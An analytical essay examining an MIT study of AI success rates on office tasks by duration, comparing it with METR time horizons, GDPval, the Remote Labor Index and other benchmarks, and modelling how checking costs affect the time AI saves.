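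A better defence is that the curve is flat for short tasks as well. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into 25 groups by duration, a straight line fitted the groups' success rates well, with a drop of about six percentage points for every tenfold increase in duration. If the 700-word limit were the main cause of the flatness, success should fall steeply until 700 words stopped being enough, then level off. The limit may hide a steeper decline among tasks that take days, but it can't explain why a one-hour task is barely harder than a ten-minute one.

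### Noise in the grades

A computer program scored METR's tasks, while the MIT study relied on one worker's opinion of each answer. If some of those opinions had little to do with the quality of the answer, they would flatten the MIT curve.

Suppose that a share *q* of the verdicts ignore quality completely and pass answers at the average rate of 60%. Those verdicts have a slope of zero, so the measured slope shrinks by roughly the share *q*:

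| Share of verdicts that ignore quality | True slope behind a measured −0.27 |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.27 |
| 25% | −0.36 |
| 50% | −0.54 |
| 75% | −1.08 |

Noise alone would therefore have to affect about three-quarters of the verdicts to turn METR's pooled slope into the MIT one. That much noise is hard to reconcile with the study's results. According to its fitted curves, the best models of summer 2025 pass 74% of the time on half-hour tasks, while small models from before 2025 pass 47% of the time on 24-hour tasks, a gap of 27 percentage points. If only a quarter of verdicts depended on quality, the pass rates of two groups of answers could differ by at most 25 points, even if every answer in one group was good and every answer in the other was bad.

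A smaller amount of noise is quite likely. Kwa and colleagues had people review changes to METR's own code. Scores from different outside contractors had a correlation of only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the code's maintainers. The contractors spent eight minutes on each review, more than twice as long as the maintainers. If the MIT graders agreed with each other about as often as those contractors did, around a quarter of their verdicts would be noise and the true slope would be about −0.36. Reviewing code is different from grading a staff roster, but both require finding faults in work that looks finished.

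Accounting for the graders' characteristics or the order of the answers doesn't bring the slope close to METR's. Among graders who failed an attention check, the release-date trend was about a fifth lower than among those who passed them all, as it should be if their grading was noisier. If noise flattened the success–duration curve by as much, their slope should have been about −0.22. It was −0.27, the same as for graders who passed every check, though the margin of error is about 0.05.

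These checks can detect carelessness, but not a mistake that most graders make, such as the leniency towards long tasks that Thinking Aides suspects. A worker can check a restaurant bill in a few minutes, but may have no quick way to tell whether a leadership programme would work. If METR's slope applied to the MIT tasks, a model that succeeds at 68% of ten-minute tasks would succeed at only 20% of 1,000-minute ones. To produce the 55% that the study reports, graders would have to accept about 44% of the inadequate answers to 1,000-minute tasks and none of the inadequate answers to ten-minute tasks. That would be very lenient, but it is possible when the answer is a well-organised outline.

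Noise should also hide differences between models, and the differences in the MIT data are small. On a task of median duration (2.75 hours), models with up to 100 billion parameters succeed about 56% of the time and larger ones about 64%. The smaller group includes several models with one to seven billion parameters, which few people would trust with professional work, but it also includes GPT-5 mini and other capable models, which narrows the gap. Success rates differ much more between models on METR's main set of software tasks, where the original GPT-4 succeeded 23% of the time and o3 65%.

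Noise in the verdicts would weaken the effects of task length and of newer models by about the same factor, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much noise could explain. For frontier models in the MIT study, the log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year. On METR's tasks they rose by about 1.5 a year, assuming a slope of −2 and the doubling time of 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models released in 2024. The effect of newer models is nearly four times weaker in the MIT data, while the effect of task length is six or seven times weaker. Even if noise explained all of the first difference, something else, such as errors in the time estimates or weaker chains of steps, would have to flatten the curve by a further factor of nearly two.

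Noise probably accounts for less than that. Companies train models heavily on work that a computer can grade, as METR notes, so real progress on its tasks was probably faster than on ordinary office writing.

Mertens and colleagues could measure the grading noise directly by having a second person grade a sample of the answers. They could also include some answers written by experienced workers. If the graders passed 65% of those, or passed them equally often on short and long tasks, the flat curve would reflect the grading more than AI's abilities.

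## Whether a flat curve means gradual change

Mertens and colleagues infer that workers are less likely to be "blindsided" if the success–duration curve is flat, because a given improvement in AI then raises the success rate on any one task only a little.

This is true if "a given improvement" means that models can handle tasks a certain number of times longer than before. In the MIT data, doubling the task duration that models can manage at a fixed success rate raises a 60% success rate by only about two percentage points. With a slope of −2, roughly that of individual models in METR's data, the same doubling would raise it by about 13 points. But the slope doesn't determine how often doublings happen. If they happened every few days, success rates would rise quickly even on a nearly flat curve.

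### Slope and trend

The slope compares short and long tasks at one moment. How fast AI gets better at tasks of a given length depends on the release-date trend, which for frontier models is a gain of 0.411 in log-odds a year. Going from 60% to 90% success takes a gain of ln 9 − ln 1.5 = 1.79. The paper doesn't make this calculation, but at its measured trend the time needed is

$$\frac{1.79}{0.411} \approx 4.4 \text{ years}$$

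This applies to five-minute tasks and week-long ones alike, and it would still apply if the curve were four times as steep.

The trend also limits how much success rates can rise in a year. Mertens and colleagues show that a success rate of *p* rises at a rate of δ*p*(1 − *p*), where δ is the trend. This rate is highest when *p* is 50%, at about ten percentage points a year. To go from 20% to 80% in one year, AI would need a trend of 2.77, nearly seven times the measured one.

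The study therefore does have evidence that change was gradual up to 2025, but it comes from the trend of 0.411, not the shallow slope. MIT FutureTech described the surges in METR's data as going from "almost never to almost always in just a few years". By contrast, going from 10% to 90% at the MIT trend would take almost 11 years.

AI success rates could also rise quickly over time with a flat curve, or slowly with a steep one. The table shows how long AI would take to go from 60% to 90% success on tasks of a given length, and how much later it would reach 90% on 120-hour tasks than on six-minute tasks.

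| | Slow trend (0.41 a year) | Fast trend (2.0 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat curve (slope −0.31)** | 4.4 years, with tasks 2.3 years apart | 11 months, with tasks 6 months apart |
| **Steep curve (slope −2)** | 4.4 years, with tasks 15 years apart | 11 months, with tasks 3 years apart |

The MIT results match the flat curve with the slow trend, and METR's latest results are close to the steep curve with the fast trend. People would have the least warning if the curve were flat and the trend fast, because AI would then become reliable at nearly all text-based work within about a year and a half.

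### When tasks of different lengths would reach 90%

Employers may start to rely on AI for a task only when its success rate passes some bar, which will depend on costs. Take 90% as an example. Setting *p* to 0.9 in the study's equation for frontier models gives the release date *R*, in years since January 2023, at which models would reach the bar on tasks of *T* minutes:

$$R = \frac{\ln 9 - 0.438 + 0.308\,\log_{10} T}{0.411}$$

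The table gives the resulting dates, assuming the trend continues. The last column keeps the trend but uses the slope of −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, with the curve placed so that the median task reaches 90% on the same date.

| Task duration | Measured slope (−0.308) | Slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Late 2027 | Early 2025 |
| 2.75 hours (the median) | Late 2028 | Late 2028 |
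| 120 hours | Early 2030 | Spring 2033 |

These durations cover the middle 98% of the study's tasks by length. The paper gives the upper end as five days, but these are 24-hour days, equal to three ordinary working weeks. Everything in this range passes 90% within about 2.3 years with the measured slope, but would take about eight years with the steeper one.

A flat curve therefore makes tasks of different lengths cross a fixed bar closer together in time. If the curve were completely flat, they would all cross on the same day. A flat curve also removes most of the early warning that people who do long tasks would get under a steep one, where they could watch AI take over short tasks years before it reached their own.

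A flat curve does give warning, because AI succeeds at some long tasks early on, and to that extent the study's inference is sound. By the study's fitted curve, frontier models succeeded at 44% of 120-hour tasks in spring 2024. With a steeper slope of −1.08, the figure would have been about 18%, a much weaker sign of what was coming.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar image in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He described a "landscape of human competence" with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He compared improving computers to water slowly flooding this land. The water had already driven out human calculators and record clerks, and he predicted that at the rate of the 1990s it would cover the peaks within another half century.

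In this picture, the water never surges, but each place still floods at a definite moment. The release-date trend corresponds to how fast the water rises, and the slope to how steep the land is. An extra metre of water moves the shoreline only a short way on a steep hillside but can flood a whole plain at once.

The real dates would be spread over more than 2.3 years, because tasks differ in much more than length. Legal, the job family with the lowest success rate, is 0.81 in log-odds below Installation, Maintenance and Repair, the family with the highest. That gap equals about two years of progress at the measured trend and is nearly as large as the gap between six-minute and 120-hour tasks. Tasks within a family probably differ a good deal too.

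### Why the doubling time misleads

The doubling time mixes the slope with the trend. When a task becomes twice as long, the log-odds of success fall by the size of the slope times log₁₀ 2. Dividing that by the yearly trend gives the time newer models need to make up the loss. In months, with β for the slope and δ for the trend, the doubling time is

$$D = 12 \times \log_{10} 2 \times \frac{|\beta|}{\delta}$$

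The study's slope of −0.308 and trend of 0.411 give a doubling time of 2.7 months. With a slope of −1.08 and the same trend, the doubling time would be 9.5 months, even though AI would be improving at every task just as fast. If the curve were completely flat and rising at any speed, the doubling time would be zero.

The measure does show how soon long tasks reach a given threshold after short ones do. Going from six minutes to 120 hours takes about ten doublings, which at 2.7 months each gives the same 2.3 years as before. In Moravec's picture, the doubling time is how fast the shoreline moves inland, which on flat land is a poor guide to how fast the water is rising.

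By the study's equation, the time horizon of frontier models (the task duration at which they succeed 60% of the time) grew 46-fold, from about an hour and a half in spring 2024 to about 68 hours in summer 2025. Over the same period, their success rate on 90-minute tasks rose by only 11 percentage points. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a large jump in time horizon is misleading when success rates barely change at either the old horizon or the new one.

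Mertens and colleagues prefer success rates for this reason, but in their introduction they compare improvement rates, including the 2.7 months, with METR's work and place them "at the upper end of existing estimates". That comparison is unreliable because the two studies' slopes are so different.

The three quality bars cause a similar confusion. The paper says that progress is "even faster" at the higher bars, and the doubling times seem to confirm this, but the failure-rate halving times point the other way:

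| Quality bar | Doubling time | Failure-rate halving time | Implied trend per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years | 0.41 |
| Average | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years | 0.44 |
| Superior | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years | 0.51 |

The doubling time is shorter at the superior bar partly because the curve is flatter there. The halving time is roughly 0.69 divided by δ*p*, so it is longer at the superior bar, where the success rate is low. The last column removes both effects by calculating the trend from the two published measures together. These values are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but they suggest that the authors are right that progress is faster at the superior bar than at the minimally sufficient one. The difference is about 25%, whereas the doubling times make it look like about 70%.

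### The same calculation for METR's tasks

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate a trend from METR's doubling times. With a slope of −2, the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025 implies a trend of about 1.1 a year. At that rate, AI would go from 60% to 90% success on tasks of a given length in 1.7 years. With the same slope, the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 implies a trend of about 2.0 a year, and the same improvement would take 11 months.

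The MIT study's doubling time is shorter than both of METR's, but its success rates rise more slowly. Measured in log-odds, AI improved two and a half to five times as fast on METR's tasks as on the MIT study's.

The calculation depends on the slope, which is uncertain. If the pooled figure of −1.08 described individual models, going from 60% to 90% would take 3.1 years at METR's earlier pace and 1.7 years at the latest one. Both are still shorter than the 4.4 years in the MIT data.

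Using one slope for the whole period is reasonable up to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the curves kept roughly the same steepness as models improved. For the 2026 models, constant steepness is an assumption. The doubling times are fairly secure, but they could change if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did.

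METR's tasks go quickly from mostly failed to mostly done because the trend is fast. If the curves were as steep but the trend were only 0.411, the horizon would double about every 18 months, and tasks of any given length would take 4.4 years to go from 60% to 90%. A worker whose tasks were all of similar length would have as much time to adapt as under the MIT study's flat curve.

Some of the difference between the trends may come from noise in the MIT grades. If a quarter of the grades were unrelated to quality, the true trend would be about 0.55 a year, and the 4.4 years would shrink to about 3.3.

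### Single tasks may change faster than the average

All of these calculations use success rates averaged over many tasks, and an average can rise smoothly while individual tasks change suddenly. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and each year AI goes from 10% to 90% success on a different one without improving at the others. The average success rate rises by eight percentage points a year, much as in the MIT study.

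METR's repeated runs suggest that something like this happens with software tasks. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a success rate near 50% didn't mean that it had an even chance of succeeding at each task.

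Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole collection. They grouped each model's attempts at each task. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person, about 60% of these groups should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Models therefore succeed or fail at a particular task more consistently than the smooth curve implies, and a new model may well succeed consistently at some tasks that earlier models consistently failed.

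The MIT data can't show whether office tasks follow this pattern, because each grader saw only one answer from each of five models. Researchers could test whether AI improves at individual tasks in steps by collecting repeated answers to the same scenario from one model and then from its successors.

If it does, how much warning people get will depend on how varied their work is. Someone with 20 different writing tasks would probably see AI become reliable at a few of them before the rest. Someone who spends all day writing product descriptions could see AI go from unusable to reliable with a single new model, even while the average for all text-based work was rising slowly.

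## Whether minimally sufficient work is automated work

A success rate measures automation only if the answers that pass need no further human work. Mertens and colleagues interpret the rate this way when they treat a grade of 7 or more as potential automation.

### What a grade of 7 means

A score of 7 means that one worker thought a manager would accept the answer, but nobody put the answer to use. Diners may complain immediately about overpriced calamari, but the flaws of a bad leadership programme could take a year to appear, so the grader has to guess at them.

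The worker also had to read the answer before grading it. The success rate is therefore the share of answers that would pass a check, which is different from the share that a firm could use without one. If 70% of a model's answers pass and the firm checks nothing, it also sends out the 30% that fail.

A 7 is also slightly worse than an average person's work, which would get an 8. A firm that wants to replace average work with equally good work should look at the average bar. Mertens and colleagues reported in April that, in spring 2024, models succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours at the minimally sufficient bar, but only on tasks of about nine minutes at the average bar.

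The fall from three hours to nine minutes looks worse than it is. With a slope of about −0.31, it corresponds to a drop of only ten percentage points in the success rate on three-hour tasks, from 50% to 40%. The July curves, which pool all 41 models, have the same quirk:

| Bar | Average success rate | Task duration at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | About 100 hours |
| Average | 49.7% | About 2.6 hours |
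| Superior | 27% | None |

A more serious consequence of a flat curve is that shortening tasks does little to make AI reliable. If success falls steeply with length, a firm can get dependable work by giving AI only short tasks. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, illustrates this with the best model in METR's data at the time. It completed about half of one-hour software tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks, and by a rough extrapolation it would have completed 99% of tasks of less than a minute.

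On the MIT curve, success rates rise much less as tasks get shorter. Up to summer 2025, frontier models reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less, and by the study's equation, no realistic task was short enough for them to reach 90%. Someone would therefore have had to check their work on short tasks as well as long ones.

### What a two-thirds success rate can hide

Thompson and Saccocio give two possible explanations for a two-thirds success rate, and a firm would have to do much more checking under one than under the other. Suppose a firm needs 90 reports a month, ten each of nine kinds, and AI writes 60 of them well enough to use. If the AI always succeeds at six kinds and always fails at the other three, the firm can learn which six it does well and stop checking those. If the AI succeeds at every kind two-thirds of the time, someone has to read all 90 reports every month.

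Even in the first case, finding out takes more work than it seems. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of how to measure the time that AI saves, uses a standard statistical rule for this. After *k* drafts without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

If a model produces five perfect drafts in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 10% takes about 30 perfect drafts, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The tests would have to be repeated for each kind of task and each new model.

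METR's repeated runs on software tasks looked more like the first case, but the MIT study has no repeated runs to compare.

A newer test suggests a mixture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row, they passed 86% of the groups on average, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%.

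If every answer had the same independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 86%, so the failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

The clusters are very small, which makes it hard to map where AI is safe. When one of the top 12 models failed on any variant in a group, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. A firm could test three versions of a task, find no errors, and still have the model fail on a fourth.

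These results probably exaggerate the problem for written work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On the text-only groups, the top nine models got all 16 answers right 83–97% of the time. But the questions are far simpler than most of the MIT tasks, and their answers are easier to check.

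### How checking eats into the time saved

A person might take 90 minutes to do a task herself and 18 minutes (20% of that time) to check a draft that AI produces almost instantly. If 30% of drafts are so bad that she starts again, she spends an average of 27 minutes per task redoing the work, for a total of 45 minutes with checking. AI has halved the time she spends, but she is still involved in every task.

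If checking takes 63 minutes (70% of the time), the total is 90 minutes and AI saves nothing. In general, with *p* for the share of drafts that pass and *c* for checking time as a share of the time it takes to do the task, the share of time saved is

$$1 - \big(c + (1-p)\big) = p - c$$

So AI saves time only if checking costs less, as a share of the original work, than the success rate.

| Drafts that pass | Checking takes 10% | Checking takes 20% | Checking takes 50% | Checking takes 70% |
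|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% saved | 30% saved | Nothing saved | 20% lost |
| 70% | 60% saved | 50% saved | 20% saved | Nothing saved |
| 90% | 80% saved | 70% saved | 40% saved | 20% saved |
| 99% | 89% saved | 79% saved | 49% saved | 29% saved |

The table is pessimistic in one respect, since people can often fix a weak draft without starting again. It also shows why better models alone don't eliminate the reviewer's work. If checking takes 20% of the time, the saving can't exceed 80% however good the drafts are. The remaining 20% is saved only when someone decides to stop checking, so a steady rise in success rates could still lead to a sudden drop in the human work a task needs.

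*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks, found that experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5's work beat the expert's on 39% of tasks. If an expert reviewed every GPT-5 attempt and redid those that weren't better than expert work, she would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, she would be slower than working alone.

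But beating an expert is a much higher standard than scoring a 7. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts again, they rated only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid just those (at most 18% of all tasks), she would work about 2.2 times as fast. Lowering the standard from "better than an expert" to "fit for use" raises the time saved from 11% to about 54%. As Lijo points out, even a perfect GPT-5 couldn't make her more than 3.6 times as fast if she still had to review everything.

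### Checking in real workplaces

Some of the best measurements come from medicine, because electronic record systems log how long doctors spend on their notes. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor then reviews and corrects. The logged savings are real but modest:

- In an emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 73 seconds per patient, or 28% of documentation time.
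- At five American institutions, clinicians who adopted scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes on records per eight scheduled hours, according to a study of 8,581 clinicians that *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises.
- In one medical group, heavy users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Most of the doctors in the pilot believed they were saving hours a week, as *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes.

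The mismatch in the last study is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* tracked what doctors at another emergency department changed in 248 AI drafts. They deleted little but added 18,140 words to the AI's 44,589. The researchers estimated that reading the drafts would take 3.1 hours and typing notes of the final length would take 17.4 hours. At the same typing speed, the additions would take almost six hours, so reading and completing the drafts would take about half as long as writing the notes from scratch. The drafts mostly needed additions, which doctors can make only if they remember what the AI left out.

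Evidence from offices is weaker because it relies on employees' own estimates, collected by Workday, a company that sells workplace software. Workday surveyed 3,200 employees in three regions, and 85% said that AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. Quartz reports that they lost about 37% of that time to correcting and rewriting the output. According to HR Dive, 77% of daily users said they checked AI's work at least as strictly as a person's.

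The number of hours spent checking also doesn't show how tiring the work is. Fortune (2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group study in which intense oversight of AI tools worsened workers' mental fatigue. Tired reviewers probably miss more mistakes. Not everyone checks, either. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that in a US survey from May 2025, about three-quarters of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time.

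### Errors that get past the check

Checking also doesn't catch every error. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

AI can also make people faster and less accurate at once. Lijo reanalysed an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly:

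| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

The consultants who got the overview saved 11.5 minutes each and gave about 24 more wrong answers per hundred. Dividing the time saved by the extra errors gives a break-even point of about 47 minutes per error. If correcting a wrong answer later takes longer than that, the consultants would have done better without AI. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same calculation works for any model.

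How much checking is worthwhile therefore depends on what an error costs. Lijo models checking as a search in which an error takes κ minutes to find on average, if there is one. Finding it early costs *R* minutes of repair, while missing it costs *c* minutes later on. The first minute of checking pays for itself only if the error rate is above

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

Lijo's own example sets κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 minutes and *c* at ten hours. Changing only the cost of a missed error, using illustrative figures, gives very different thresholds for an internal memo and a legal filing.

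| Document | Cost of a missed error | Error rate below which checking stops paying | Error-free drafts needed to establish that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | 1 hour | 10% | About 30 |
| Lijo's example | 10 hours | 0.85% | About 350 |
| Legal filing | 100 hours | 0.08% | About 3,600 |

A wrong date in a memo confuses a colleague and leads to a second email, but a filing that cites a non-existent case could damage the client's case and the lawyer's career, so 100 hours may be too low.

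Under the MIT study's projections, 3–12% of answers would score below 7 in 2030. That rate is around the memo's threshold but dozens of times too high for the filing. The comparison is rough because an answer below 7 may be clumsy rather than wrong. Minimally sufficient work could soon be fully automated work for the memo, but it would still be a draft for the filing.

In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the error rate also checks less as AI improves. As long as checking is still worthwhile, better drafts mostly save her time and don't reduce the number of errors that get through. The danger is that she overestimates the AI. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked much less, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong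 figure. The experiment involved no people, but a worker who has seen a long run of good drafts could easily underestimate the error rate too.

### Human work is often only sufficient too

All of this holds AI to a standard that people often miss. On the final set of original questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time. The best models scored higher on a single try, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. Kelly and colleagues attribute every human miss to the tester rather than to an unclear question. Experts also disagree about what good work is. The graders in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time, and when new experts re-rated the GPT-5 attempts that had lost to a human's work, they preferred the AI's version in 23% of cases.

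Firms check human work as well. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left this out of their estimates, although a professional would normally review her own work or have a supervisor do it. Including it increases the time AI saves. Suppose that a supervisor spends as long reviewing an AI's draft as a junior colleague's, and that she also reviews the drafts someone has to redo. In the earlier example, with a 70% success rate and checking that takes 20% of the writing time, AI then saves 64% of the writing time instead of 50%. If checking takes 70%, AI saves almost half instead of nothing. Similarly, a fair measure of AI's errors would be how many more get through than when a person does the work. The MIT study can't provide that comparison because its workers graded no human answers.

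AI is also getting better at meeting higher standards. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 frontier models will produce at least average work 85–96% of the time and superior work 78–91% of the time. At the pace implied by their figures for superior work, a success rate of 27% would rise to 60% in a little under three years. AI may already be reliable enough to do some narrow tasks unsupervised. A small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 of Lijo's financial briefs with no errors of its own, and having a larger model review its drafts only added time and expense.

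Better work doesn't always remove the need for checking, though. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own writing but reported no clear time savings. They were responsible for the patients, so they still had to verify everything.

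## What other tests of AI on paid work show

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them well enough for a client to accept. In the MIT study, frontier models from the same year produced acceptable answers to about 70% of 90-minute tasks. Both figures can be right because the AI had to produce very different things in the two studies. How much we can learn about jobs from either figure depends partly on whether a short scenario containing everything the AI needs fairly represents paid work.

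### GDPval: finished files against a professional's

Mertens and colleagues consider OpenAI's GDPval the closest comparison to their study. To build it, Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. In the MIT study, GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, and graders needed only six months' experience.

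A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average. The AI gets a request, often with reference files (up to 38), and must return a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or PDF. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a customer. The prices are in a spreadsheet, the AI has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and the quote has to be an Excel file. In the MIT study, the prompt would have included the prices, and the model would have written the quote as text.

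An expert in the same occupation then compares the AI's version with a professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. When OpenAI released the test in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, and in April OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9%. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead listed scores on GDPval-AA, a variant in which an AI judge compares models with each other, so those scores can't be converted into a win rate against people.

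GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to inspect its files before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Good layout may also have helped models win some comparisons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, Claude Opus 4.1 did much better on slides (48%) and PDFs (46%) than on plain text, although the plain-text tasks also came from different kinds of work.

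GDPval therefore gives little reason to think that AI fails at tasks just because they involve files. Its standard is also stricter than the MIT study's. At most 18% of GPT-5's work was bad or catastrophic, so roughly four-fifths of it was "fit for use". That is somewhat higher than the MIT study's figure for frontier models that summer, even though GDPval's tasks take people longer.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

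For the Remote Labor Index, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI bought past work from freelancers for an average of $41 per project. They added some examples from elsewhere and kept 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

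The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows several of the paid jobs used to test AI. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus photorealistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. In another, a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. A third client sends a scanned plan and photos of a home and wants a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

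Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. But almost all the AI's work fails, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

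Having human evaluators open the files affects the results. For the bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made by an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. An AI judge that the researchers had calibrated on older models put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators.

Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that need interaction with people, and work that is hard to assess on a web page, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects lean heavily towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling, which were weak areas for AI in 2025. The MIT researchers, by contrast, kept only tasks that GPT-4 had rated as ones a language model could speed up. These choices lower the success rate in the first study and raise it in the MIT study, so neither rate is an estimate for all paid work.

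### What self-contained tasks leave out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include real files, but they share a weakness with the MIT study, which is that the AI gets all the necessary information at the start and submits its work only once. Employees often have to find out what their boss wants, ask colleagues for missing facts, and revise a draft after comments. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a version of GDPval with less context in the prompt, and the models did worse. Brand and Burnham think the tests' usual set-up is more realistic for freelance projects, since a freelancer also starts with little more than a brief.

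The company Mercor designed its test, APEX-Agents, to make the information harder to find. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the AI has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a file system that also contains another client's documents and privacy laws from elsewhere. The tasks take people only about two hours, but the best score in February 2026 was 30%, while the best model scored 74% on GDPval.

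The clutter probably explains part of that gap, but it may have other causes too. Mercor's experts revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, the models had no web access, and an AI judge checked the answers against a list of required facts. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the awkward tools Mercor gave the models hurt their performance.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability. Epoch is only one employer, and its standard is surely higher than a 7 on the MIT scale. Still, the result shows that the best models of November 2026 could do very well on self-contained tests and fall short in a workplace.

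Records of actual chatbot use, such as Anthropic's Economic Index and work by Tomlinson and colleagues, avoid the problem of invented scenarios. But people tend to bring a chatbot work that they expect it to handle. This is a particular problem for measuring how success changes with task duration. If people give AI only the long tasks that suit it, or break long tasks into pieces first, long tasks will look easier for AI than they are. Patwardhan and colleagues also call usage a lagging indicator, because technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

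Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that broad tests like these are wrong to select work by its share of GDP or from O\*NET, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, where they expect the best models to matter most. That is a sensible way to track the most advanced uses of AI, but a broad list such as O\*NET is better for the MIT researchers' question of what AI can do in ordinary jobs.

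### Why the scores are so far apart

| | MIT study | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Made by** | MIT FutureTech | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| **Size** | 6,648 O\*NET tasks | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 480 tasks | 240 projects |
| **What the AI delivers** | Up to 700 words of text | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files | Mostly text, based on cluttered files | 3D models, designs, video, audio and other finished work |
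| **Time for a person** | Median 2.75 hours | Average 7 hours | Average 2 hours | Median 11.5 hours, average 29 |
| **Who judges** | A worker with experience of the occupation | Experts in the occupation | An AI | Trained evaluators and experts |
| **Standard for success** | A manager would accept it without edits | At least as good as a professional's version | Contains the required facts | At least as good as the freelancer's version, and acceptable to a client |
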